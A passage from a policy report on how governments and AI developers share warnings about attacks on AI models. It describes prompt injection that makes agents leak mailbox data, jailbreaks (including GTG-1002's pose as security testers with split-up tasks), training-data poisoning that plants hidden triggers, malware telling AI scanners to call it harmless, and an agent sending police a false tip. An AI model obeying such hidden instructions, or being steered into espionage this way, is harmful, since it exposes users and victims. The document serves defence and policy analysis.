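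McHugh's main rule is to label an attack by what the attacker wants. An attacker can ask an agent for a customer's record in countless ways, but McHugh treats these requests as one attack if they target the same tool and seek the same result. The analyst separately notes the wording and what the product did. The analyst also records the attacker's goals in order, because an attacker might first have the agent list its tools and then have it use one to read files.

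He also separates two kinds of "privilege escalation". In alignment bypass, the attacker gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse. In capability abuse, the attacker misuses permissions that the agent already has, and there may be no refusal to overcome. EchoLeak was mainly capability abuse, as is case A, while case B is alignment bypass. The distinction helps a recipient send the warning to the right people. Engineers who control an agent's permissions can do a lot about capability abuse, but alignment bypass is more the job of those who train the model or run its filters.

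The model suits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. A typical jailbreak has no hidden text and no separate route for the results, since the answer appears on the attacker's screen. Most of the differences between jailbreaks would therefore go into a single field, alignment bypass. Case C hardly fits, because each query may be an ordinary question.

The seven fields are not yet a tested standard. McHugh does not report an experiment in which several analysts label the same attacks, and he expects analysts to disagree about where one goal ends and the next begins. His best precedent is NIST's Phish Scale, which rates phishing emails by their visible warning signs and by how well the story suits the recipient. It gives organisations a consistent way to compare emails with completely different wording.

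### A record for case A

The following fictional record combines McHugh's components with items from CISA's checklist. It omits the hidden text because a working prompt could help an attacker.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | An agent read a web page and sent part of its user's mailbox to an outside server |
| Delivery | Indirect, through a page that the agent opened during a task |
| Carrier (the harmless-looking content) | A product support article |
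| Concealment | Text formatted so that human visitors could not see it |
| Context-break | A suggestion that the user's task was over and a new one had begun |
| Privilege escalation | Capability abuse: the agent could already read the mailbox and open web addresses |
| Payload | Find recent invoices, then copy details from them into a web request |
| Return channel | A web request to the attacker's server |
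| Persistence | None found: the agent did not save the instruction |
| ATLAS techniques | Indirect prompt injection; exfiltration through an agent's tools |
| Indicators | Addresses of the page and the receiving server, with the dates of use |
| System affected | Name and version of the model, and the tools connected to it |
| Success rate | 6 of 20 attempts in the sender's tests |
| Mitigation | Ask the user before sending mailbox data to a new address |
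| Source and confidence | The sender's own logs; high |
| Sharing limit | TLP:AMBER |

A recipient could block the two addresses immediately. Its staff could also use the entries from delivery to return channel to write their own version of the attack and test it on their own agent. This takes more effort than pasting in the original text, and a failed attempt would be hard to interpret because the agent might be safe or the staff might have left out something important.

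Recording the success rate helps a little with that problem. The same prompt can work once and fail the next time, so McHugh recommends recording an expected range instead of a yes or no. A recipient that knew the attack had worked in 6 of 20 attempts would not stop testing after two failures.

### Sending the record to other organisations

Security teams often exchange threat data in STIX, a machine-readable format. A STIX file, called a bundle, contains linked objects that represent things such as indicators, techniques and attackers. A companion standard, TAXII, covers how computers exchange the files. In case A, the sender could turn both addresses into indicators, and a recipient's security software could load them automatically.

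Defenders can share ATLAS labels the same way. Colter and colleagues describe how MITRE converted ATLAS into STIX 2.1, following the structure it already used for ATT&CK. Analysts can therefore view both catalogues in the same tool and link a report to a technique in either.

The other fields have no agreed place in the format. The current version, STIX 2.1, dates from June 2021, before researchers identified prompt injection in 2022. McHugh lists an extension for his components as future work. Until companies agree on one, a sender can describe the concealment and payload in ordinary prose, which a person has to read, or create its own fields, which other companies' software may not be able to process. A common extension would make reports easier to sort and compare. It would not let a firewall recognise "a suggestion that the user's task was over", because that requires software that can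 interpret language.

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing website, launched in September 2024, also lets contributors exchange whole incident reports. The information it collects is based on a STIX 2.1 bundle. Contributors describe the AI system, its users, the attacker and how the incident was detected. Colter and colleagues compare the scheme with the CVE register and with ASIAS, a similar MITRE programme for aviation.

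MITRE says that anyone can submit a report, but only a community of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. Liaghati and Baker say that organisations share incidents under a data-sharing agreement and that MITRE keeps them in a protected database. They also hoped to show trends across many incidents on a dashboard, but in 2024 could present only a "notional" version.

It is hard to tell how much organisations use the scheme. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), the MITRE research group behind the project, promised in its plans for 2025 to speed up incident sharing. Cunningham and Dotter describe the new catalogue entries and easier ways to submit them, but do not say how many incidents have been shared. The project's partners in both 2024 and 2026 were mostly banks, security firms and other large users of technology. Of the seven companies that made the first White House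 commitments in 2023, only Microsoft was listed as a partner in either year. Other developers may still receive the data, since an organisation need not be a project partner to receive incident reports.

### What a developer does with a warning

A developer usually starts by checking whether the attack works on its own products. Testers can keep the attacker's goal fixed while they change the wording, the hiding place or the type of document. They also need to test the model with its usual tools and permissions, because a model that only repeats a hidden instruction in a chat window may do damage once it has access to a mailbox. MITRE has developed scripts that imitate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and let testers choose which model to use. Cunningham and Dotter say that MITRE plans to publish the code, which should make it easier to repeat the test on several models.

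If the attack works, the developer can search its logs for earlier victims. An exact search for the hidden text or the receiving address is quick, and a match is strong evidence. McHugh suggests a broader search by meaning, which could find any request targeting the same tool, however the attacker phrased it. Both methods require logs of what the model read and did. For this reason, Colter and colleagues list logging among the mitigations in ATLAS, on the advice of the chipmaker Intel.

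Banning accounts makes sense in only some cases. In case A, the account that carried out the attack belongs to the victim, so the developer should warn its owner. In case B, the developer can ban the person who sent the jailbreak after considering whether they might be a researcher. In case C, bans are a main remedy, but the operators may open new accounts, so it helps to share the payment details or addresses that link the accounts.

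The developer can also change its defences. Colter and colleagues describe controlling a model's inputs, monitoring its outputs, and training it further to follow safety policies. The developer can also use examples of the new attack to update a classifier, a separate program that labels text as safe or unsafe, usually without retraining the main model. For case A, it may be simpler to restrict where the agent can send data, since that works even when the model follows the hidden instruction.

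Each defence can block legitimate use. Adams and colleagues describe a trade-off between catching every variation of an attack and avoiding false alarms, which also applies to language. If a jailbreak relies on role-play, a filter that blocked all role-play would stop it, but would also block many legitimate users, such as novelists and language students. A warning that contains only malicious examples is therefore not enough to build a good filter. The developer also needs harmless examples that resemble the attack.

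### Transfer between models and reworded attacks

In 2026, the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* described a prompt-injection exploit aimed at coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, which ran on four models in total. A warning from either company would have been relevant to the other. But this was one exploit against two products that do similar work, so it is weak evidence of how often attacks transfer in general.

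Other attacks have transferred less well. McHugh cites ReNeLLM, a 2024 study in which placing a forbidden request inside a harmless-looking task worked well on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 but not on the Llama 2 chat models. All of these models are now old, and the result shows only that a method can succeed on two developers' models and fail on a third's.

In a 2025 example, the security company Check Point found malicious software containing a message that told any AI system examining the file to report it as harmless. None of the language models Check Point tested obeyed. McHugh still considers the sample worth sharing, because a better-written message might work and companies increasingly use AI to examine suspicious files. But recipients would need to know about the failure, or they might spend days defending against an attack that has never worked.

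There is also some evidence that describing methods helps defenders recognise attacks. In a 2026 study that McHugh cites, Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 a structured list of jailbreak methods, and its score at detecting jailbreaks rose from 65.9 to 78.0 per cent. This supports sharing descriptions as well as strings, although GPT-5 still made many errors with the list. McHugh acknowledges that the result does not validate his own seven fields. The study also did not measure whether a filter trained on one version of an attack would stop a reworded version.

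McHugh argues that filters that match patterns in text can catch some hidden text and crude attempts to override instructions, but tend to miss attacks that express the same idea differently or delay the harmful action. He bases this on how the attacks work and leaves measuring success rates across families of models to future research. A developer can test its own filter by writing several versions of a reported attack, training the filter on some of them, and checking whether it stops the rest.

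## What can governments tell AI developers that they do not know?

An AI developer knows far more than any government agency about what happens on its own service, but governments have other sources of information. They spy on attackers, hear from victims, and employ people who test models by attacking them to find weaknesses. The public evidence is much better for this testing than for the other two sources, partly because intelligence agencies seldom describe their successes.

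### Who is attacking, and why

In case C, where a network of accounts copies a model, the developer may notice that the accounts share a payment method but not know who is paying. An intelligence agency might know from intercepted messages that the operators work for a particular foreign company and have already bought another thousand accounts. The developer would then expect bans to delay the operators by only a few days, and might focus on checking new customers instead. If the operators turned out to be a few students, bans would probably be enough.

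Knowing an attacker's plans is even more useful when the attack leaves few traces. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) studies attacks that secretly change how a model behaves, mostly by poisoning its training data. It cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A developer that reads samples of a huge training set is unlikely to come across 250 bad documents.

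Banerjee and Aarne also imagine an attack in 2028 in which Chinese operatives steal engineers' login details, work out how a company filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with poisoned code that passes the filters. The company discovers the problem only months after releasing the model. A warning would help most before training began, when an agency that had heard of the plan could tell the company to check those engineers' accounts and change its filters.

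The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center exists partly to do such work. The NSA now calls it the Super Intelligence Security Center because a recent executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. According to the NSA's page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the centre works through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, academia and other parts of government. The centre is in the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.

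The NSA defines its subject as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Read broadly, this definition fits case B, the jailbreak that breaches no computer, better than CISA's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. But the centre's stated purpose is to promote secure AI in national security systems and among military contractors, so a chatbot for the general public may not be its priority.

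A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, directs the NSA to work with industry through the centre on the security of data centres and advanced AI, together with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The work could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA's description of the centre gives no example of a warning to a developer, so outsiders cannot judge how often the centre sends one or whether recipients find it useful.

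### How secret information reaches a company

Agencies classify intelligence mainly to protect their sources and methods. A human source who is exposed can be killed. If the NSA is reading a group's messages and a warning repeats their contents, the group will probably find another way to communicate. The agency then loses the source and can no longer use it to warn later victims.

An agency can avoid most of this risk by briefing an employee of the developer who has a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information after a background check. That employee can hear the full account, including how sure the agency is and why, but isn't allowed to repeat it to colleagues without clearances. Those colleagues could include the engineer in charge of the filter that needs changing. Normally only American citizens can hold a US clearance, and AI developers hire researchers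 from many countries. A small developer may have no employees with clearances.

Alternatively, the agency can declassify a summary that leaves out whatever would expose the source. In the 2015 Act, Congress told agencies to develop procedures for using both methods for ordinary cyber attacks, by promptly sharing classified indicators with cleared company staff and releasing other information that they could declassify.

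In case C, a summary could work well. Suppose a classified report quotes a message in which an engineer at a foreign company describes buying 400 accounts from a reseller. The NSA could give the developer the 400 account names, tell it that one operation controls them, and say how confident it is. The developer can then investigate those accounts without learning about the message. But it has to take the agency's word for some of this, which is uncomfortable if a few of the accounts seem to belong to real customers.

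Governments sometimes also name the attacker in public. In May 2023, the NSA, CISA and agencies in four allied countries attributed a campaign against American infrastructure to Volt Typhoon, a group they linked to the Chinese state. They also published commands the group had used so that defenders could search their own logs for them. Developers can learn from attribution whether an attacker has the money and patience to return, but they need other information to identify which accounts to close.

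### What victims report

Suppose the hidden instruction in case A hijacks a hospital's agent and then a law firm's, and the two agents run on models from different developers. Each developer can see at most its own part of the attack. If both victims report it to CISA, or to ISACs that pass the reports on, CISA can see that the receiving address is the same in both reports and warn both developers, along with any others whose agents read the open web.

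Victims also see effects that do not appear in a developer's logs. An AI agent recently sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Detectives can check such a tip against their other evidence, while the developer's logs might show only that the agent had successfully submitted a message. In case B, police might find the jailbreak on a suspect's laptop after an arrest. When an attacker uses downloaded weights, the developer has no logs, so victims and investigators may be its only source of information.

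Many victims, however, will not know that a model was involved, let alone which one. Even CISA's November 2026 alert on offensive frameworks did not identify the models used in the attacks. Before a victim's report can help a developer, someone has to link the break-in to a particular model or account, and the evidence for that may be on the attacker's machine.

The US government has begun to collect a related kind of report. In their October 2026 practices, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask organisations that train and test agents to share "control incidents" and near misses with CAISI and the NSA centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies could use these reports to tell one developer about a failure that another has just had. But the reports come from developers and cover only agents that exceed their limits without being told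 to, which leaves out all three cases. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, creates a separate clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

### How well do agents resist government testers?

Government testers can produce information that neither the developer nor attackers have yet. The clearest published example is agent hijacking, CAISI's name for the kind of prompt injection in case A. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is now old, but the change in results is still instructive.

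The testers used AgentDojo, free software from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, an agent doing a legitimate task for its user comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries them out. In AgentDojo's existing results, this version of Claude was among the best models at resisting such attacks.

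CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model. They designed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back, so the attacks could not succeed just by exploiting details of the tasks they were designed on. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker would not need to know much about the victim's system.

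A second experiment tested the effect of repeating attacks. Across five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious program or sending personalised phishing emails, the attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 per cent. If every attempt had independently had a 57 per cent chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time, while others needed only a few more tries. CAISI advises testers to look at each task separately, because an average hides the difference between a harmless email and the theft of a user's files.

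CAISI published its improvements to the software, so a developer that had never spoken to the agency could run the same tests. A public test may be more useful than a written warning because it shows a developer how its own product behaves. The results also show why a test goes out of date. A developer that tested its agent only against the older attacks would have seen reassuring figures while attackers switched to other methods.

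CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) describes a much larger exercise, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though with so many attempts a single success is a fairly easy standard to meet. The models differed sharply in how many attacks worked on them, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

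CAISI, UK AISI, Gray Swan and several developers tried successful attacks on other models and found that some families of attacks worked across many models and situations. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. This is much better evidence about whether attacks transfer between models than one exploit against two coding agents. It implies that an agency with limited time should first send warnings about attacks that beat the best-defended model, because other developers probably have the same weakness. CAISI will also receive the competition's data on attack strategies, a collection that no single developer has from its own traffic.

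### What testers told OpenAI and Anthropic

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. The accounts describe government findings that led the companies to make changes.

In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and websites for its user. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could in some circumstances have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but later showed that the flaws could be combined with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI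 fixed it within one business day.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI was closer to case B. From May 2025, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work on many different requests, against the safeguards that stop OpenAI's products from helping with biological weapons. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the two organisations met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change its products, and others led it to correct how it enforced its policies or to retrain parts of its classifiers. OpenAI does not say how long each repair took or how many of the reported weaknesses remained.

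UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so an ordinary user doing the same would probably have been banned. But the testers had advantages that attackers lack, because OpenAI gave them unpublished details of its safeguards and switched off its system for banning accounts. The weaknesses they found may have been very hard for anyone else to find.

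Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI access to its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that detect jailbreaks, before and after it released models such as Claude Opus 4. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the agencies' testers got past early versions of the classifiers with prompt injections, and that Anthropic patched those flaws. The testers also found that disguised requests could escape detection, which led to better filters. One universal jailbreak exposed a more general problem, so Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. Anthropic reports daily contact with the testers during critical periods but gives no repair times.

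Both companies chose what to disclose and gained some good publicity. The agencies have confirmed that the work took place but have not added their own measurements. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts for details, and so does UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Even so, the results show that a government can tell a developer about a jailbreak without first deciding whether it counts as a cyber attack. Governments already share this information under testing agreements, though CISA's playbook seems to leave it out.

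However, the agencies share this knowledge with one company at a time. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes receiving a warning based on tests of the other's safeguards, although the agencies were examining both companies' safeguards in the same months. The competition results suggest that some findings from one company would have applied to the other. The agencies may have passed on general lessons privately, but a company that gives testers its safeguard designs will want them kept from its competitors.

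Governments can also share their expertise with developers in the form of a finished tool. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse its models for nuclear purposes. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that Anthropic has used the classifier on real conversations and that early data look good. Anthropic also planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers. AI companies cannot easily judge which nuclear questions are dangerous, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. A classifier can let them use some of the government's judgement without access to that knowledge.

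### Testing in 2026

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI extended this work to most of the leading American developers. CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called those two partnerships "ongoing". CAISI could therefore still share findings about either company's models with that company in the same way.

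The White House soon restricted what CAISI could say in public. Officials told it to remove the announcement of the May agreements, and in June they told it to stop publishing assessments of models while officials carried out Executive Order 14409. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who said CAISI was still testing models internally. OpenAI argued for preserving the unit's role. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research and had no permanent director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

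A halt to publication need not stop CAISI from telling a developer about a flaw in that developer's own model, but it hurts outside researchers and companies that have no agreement with CAISI, because they can no longer learn from new reports as they could from the hijacking tests. Some related work still becomes public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISI.

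Britain's pre-release access has also become less certain. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first giving it to UK AISI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI can still find weaknesses after a release, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, but by then customers are already using the model.

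### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 sets up a second system for testing models, with the intelligence and security agencies in charge. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must develop classified tests of how capable a model is at cyber attack and defence. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

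Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps select those partners. An earlier draft of the order set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order says that section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

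The order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not explain the phrase. Under a general provision at the end, the order also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government, so a developer that hands over its model cannot insist on seeing the results. The order is more detailed about protecting what developers give the government, whose access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risks and intellectual property.

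An assessment under section 3 would also differ from the findings CAISI gave OpenAI, because the benchmark measures what a model could do for an attacker, while CAISI found ways to attack the product. A high score might lead a developer to strengthen its safeguards or limit who can use the model. But the assessment would not reveal a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards unless the agencies also tested for jailbreaks.

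Thirty days may not be long enough to repeat the work UK AISI and OpenAI did in 2025, when they spent more than three months finding weaknesses, strengthening the safeguards and testing again. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could be too short to identify some risks, and that voluntary participation could leave gaps if major developers decline. It also points out that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would attract attackers.

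Officials said the framework was ready by its deadline of 1 August 2026. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, CBS News, 2026). By then, federal agencies had been sued over the secrecy (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, Hale, 2026). The White House did discuss the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the largest developers may know much more about it than the public or their smaller competitors do.

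### Does classification make warnings late or vague?

Critics of the order worry that secrecy will keep useful information from the people who need it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects participating companies to learn their own models' scores, but thinks developers without clearances may not. Many security professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure would not either. The analysts cited by Hindustan Times doubt that security agencies would share findings as openly as CAISI used to.

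There are good reasons to keep parts of the system secret. Hickok accepts that a published benchmark would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect. A developer could also train a model to do well on known questions, making the score meaningless. NIST has a separate programme that tests models on data it keeps from developers, according to ExecutiveGov. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that early knowledge of a model's abilities could help the government in cyber attack and defence, and that the government would naturally want to keep it private.

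These reasons justify hiding the test questions and some of the results, but they are weaker grounds for hiding the rules. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares the order with export controls, under which the government published technical thresholds for encryption and computer hardware but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could tell whether the rules applied to them without learning how the government would examine a product. AI capabilities are harder to quantify than encryption key length, but agencies could at least describe which capabilities trigger a review.

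Warnings about live attacks raise a different problem, because the details that make them useful can also reveal their source. The NSA could hand over the 400 account names in case C fairly safely if the developer might plausibly have found them itself. But suppose the agency learns of a jailbreak that only five people in a foreign intelligence service know. If the developer suddenly blocks it, those five may guess that somebody is reading their messages. The agency could wait until the method spreads, but then the warning would come late. Or it could tell the developer only that foreign services are using jailbreaks, which the developer surely knows already.

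It is not known how often this happens. The one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent shows how fast sharing can be when an agency finds a flaw by testing and has no source to protect. No comparable figure has been published for warnings that began as classified intelligence, so the two cannot be compared. Without exposing any source, agencies could publish the typical delay between learning of an attack on an AI developer and giving that developer information its engineers are free to use.

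## What do AI developers report, by choice and by law?

Government testers usually report a finding only to the company whose model they tested. The largest developers warn each other through a private channel, and several publish accounts of attackers they have caught. California and the European Union now require some reports, but mostly for incidents that have already caused serious harm.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

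Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats to their most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of preparation with the companies' experts and lawyers. The companies needed lawyers because competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law, and because describing a weakness can reveal trade secrets.

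The agreement lets members tell each other about weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Members may also share threats, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model and which cyber indicators they left behind. The agreement covers dangerous capabilities too, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyber attacks.

Case B, the jailbreak that breaches no computer, therefore fits the agreement much better than it fits CISA's playbook. But the Forum intends the exchange only for major risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical and biological weapons and advanced cyber attacks. The members might decide that the attack in case A, where a hidden instruction makes an agent leak one user's data, is too ordinary to share unless the same method could cause much more harm.

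The agreement also restricts what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A company that receives a competitor's jailbreak may test its own model with it, improve a filter or plan for an emergency. It may also generate training data from the jailbreak, but only to fix a known safety gap. Using the jailbreak to make a more capable product would break the agreement.

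Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had improved their safeguards as a result. They had also produced guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are questions that could have a harmless or a dangerous purpose. This is encouraging, but the Forum has not published how many warnings members sent, how quickly, or any example of an attack that a warning prevented.

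Companies outside the Forum do not receive the warnings. The Forum still had six members when its executive director testified to Congress in June (Meserole, 2026), and xAI, for example, was not one of them. The Forum wants to try sharing with other leading developers and is exploring how to share with governments. In November it proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the scores that security teams use to rank software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a scale based on how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. A developer that received fifty jailbreaks at once could use such scores to decide which to test first.

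OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun to use the Forum against case C, the network of accounts that copies a model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* attributes this to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed taking part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment. In February 2026, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities, and OpenAI had complained to Congress about DeepSeek. If the same operators buy accounts from several developers, an address or payment method that one developer finds could lead another to accounts it had not suspected.

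The companies still share only limited information about copying because they are unsure what antitrust rules allow. Few people would object if competitors cooperated to stop a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons. But copying mostly threatens the developers' profits, and companies that agree on which customers to turn away can look like a cartel. The developers reply that copied models often lack safeguards, which makes copying a danger to the public. By April, they had not published evidence of how much Chinese progress depends on copying.

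### Public threat reports

Several developers publish reports on people who misuse their models. Most of these reports describe spies and criminals who used a model as a tool, and only some describe attacks on the model itself. The two often occur together, because a user with a harmful purpose may first have to get past the model's refusals.

OpenAI and Microsoft published joint findings in February 2024 about five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models, and OpenAI closed the groups' accounts. OpenAI has since issued regular reports, and by October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks. Their activities included influence campaigns, scams and attempts to write malicious software. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic banned the accounts, built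 a new detection tool and gave technical indicators to the authorities.

Google and Microsoft also run large cyber security businesses, so they can connect activity on their models with activity on victims' networks. In November 2025, for example, Google's threat intelligence staff described experimental malware that prompted the company's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code to avoid detection. Such malware is still a file on a computer, so other defenders can look for it with ordinary tools.

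In the same month, Microsoft described SesameOp, malware it had found while investigating a break-in. The malware received its commands through an OpenAI service for building AI assistants. Microsoft told OpenAI, which disabled the attacker's access key and account, and the two companies investigated together. OpenAI could act immediately because an access key identifies one customer, whereas a jailbreak may work for anyone.

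Developers outside the Forum, including small ones, can read these reports for free. The reports are less useful as urgent warnings because the companies choose which cases to publish, usually publish them after closing the accounts involved, and tend to summarise the prompts. Before the 2025 agreement, the Forum partly made up for these limits by connecting researchers at other member companies with the people behind some of OpenAI's threat reports and Anthropic's work on jailbreaks.

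### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

The best-known threat report is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published on 13 November 2025. It describes a group that Anthropic called GTG-1002 and linked with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

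The attackers first had to jailbreak Claude. They claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences and divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

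Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It did not publicly name the victims or the agencies, so outsiders cannot tell how detailed its private warnings were.

Security researchers soon complained that they could do little with the public version because it contained no internet addresses, file hashes or other indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, suspected that Anthropic had left them out to avoid scrutiny. Without these indicators, companies that were not on Anthropic's list could not search their own logs for the group, and independent experts could not check the claim about China. Anthropic also had to correct its statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second to say that it had made thousands of requests, often several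 per second. A defender who relied on the first version to set an alarm would have set it far too high.

Part of this criticism has a reasonable answer. According to Anthropic, the attackers mostly used common open-source tools. Hashes of these tools would also match the files of many innocent security testers. Beaumont himself thought existing defences would probably detect the tools. Anthropic may also have given better indicators to the victims and authorities privately. None of this explains why Anthropic could not publish the attackers' internet addresses once it had closed their accounts.

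AI developers could learn more from the report than network defenders could. It described the technique fairly well, so developers could pose as security testers, split an attack into small tasks and check whether their own models complied. It gave defenders almost nothing to load into a blocking tool.

### Scores on the White House commitments

The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments promised to work toward information sharing. To check whether they did, Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, including four on information sharing. Two researchers separately answered every question for each of 16 companies, using only the companies' public documents. They agreed on about 76 per cent of the answers and settled the rest by discussing them with colleagues.

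| Question about information sharing | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Does it share with other companies? | 9 |
| Does it share with governments? | 2 |
| Does it belong to a forum or mechanism for sharing? | 16 |
| Does that forum share information about risks? | 7 |

Every company met the criterion for belonging to a forum by joining a consortium run by NIST, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members shared non-public information with the government there. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies with evidence of sharing with governments, and they earned that point for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models. OpenAI met all four criteria.

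The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. The researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, three months before the Forum agreement, so its six members might score higher today. Access for testers also counted as sharing with government, so even a perfect score would not prove that a company had ever reported a live attack.

### What the law requires

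California and the EU already require developers of advanced models to report certain incidents, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. CISA is close to finishing a rule for critical infrastructure that would probably apply to large AI developers, since it covers the information technology sector.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
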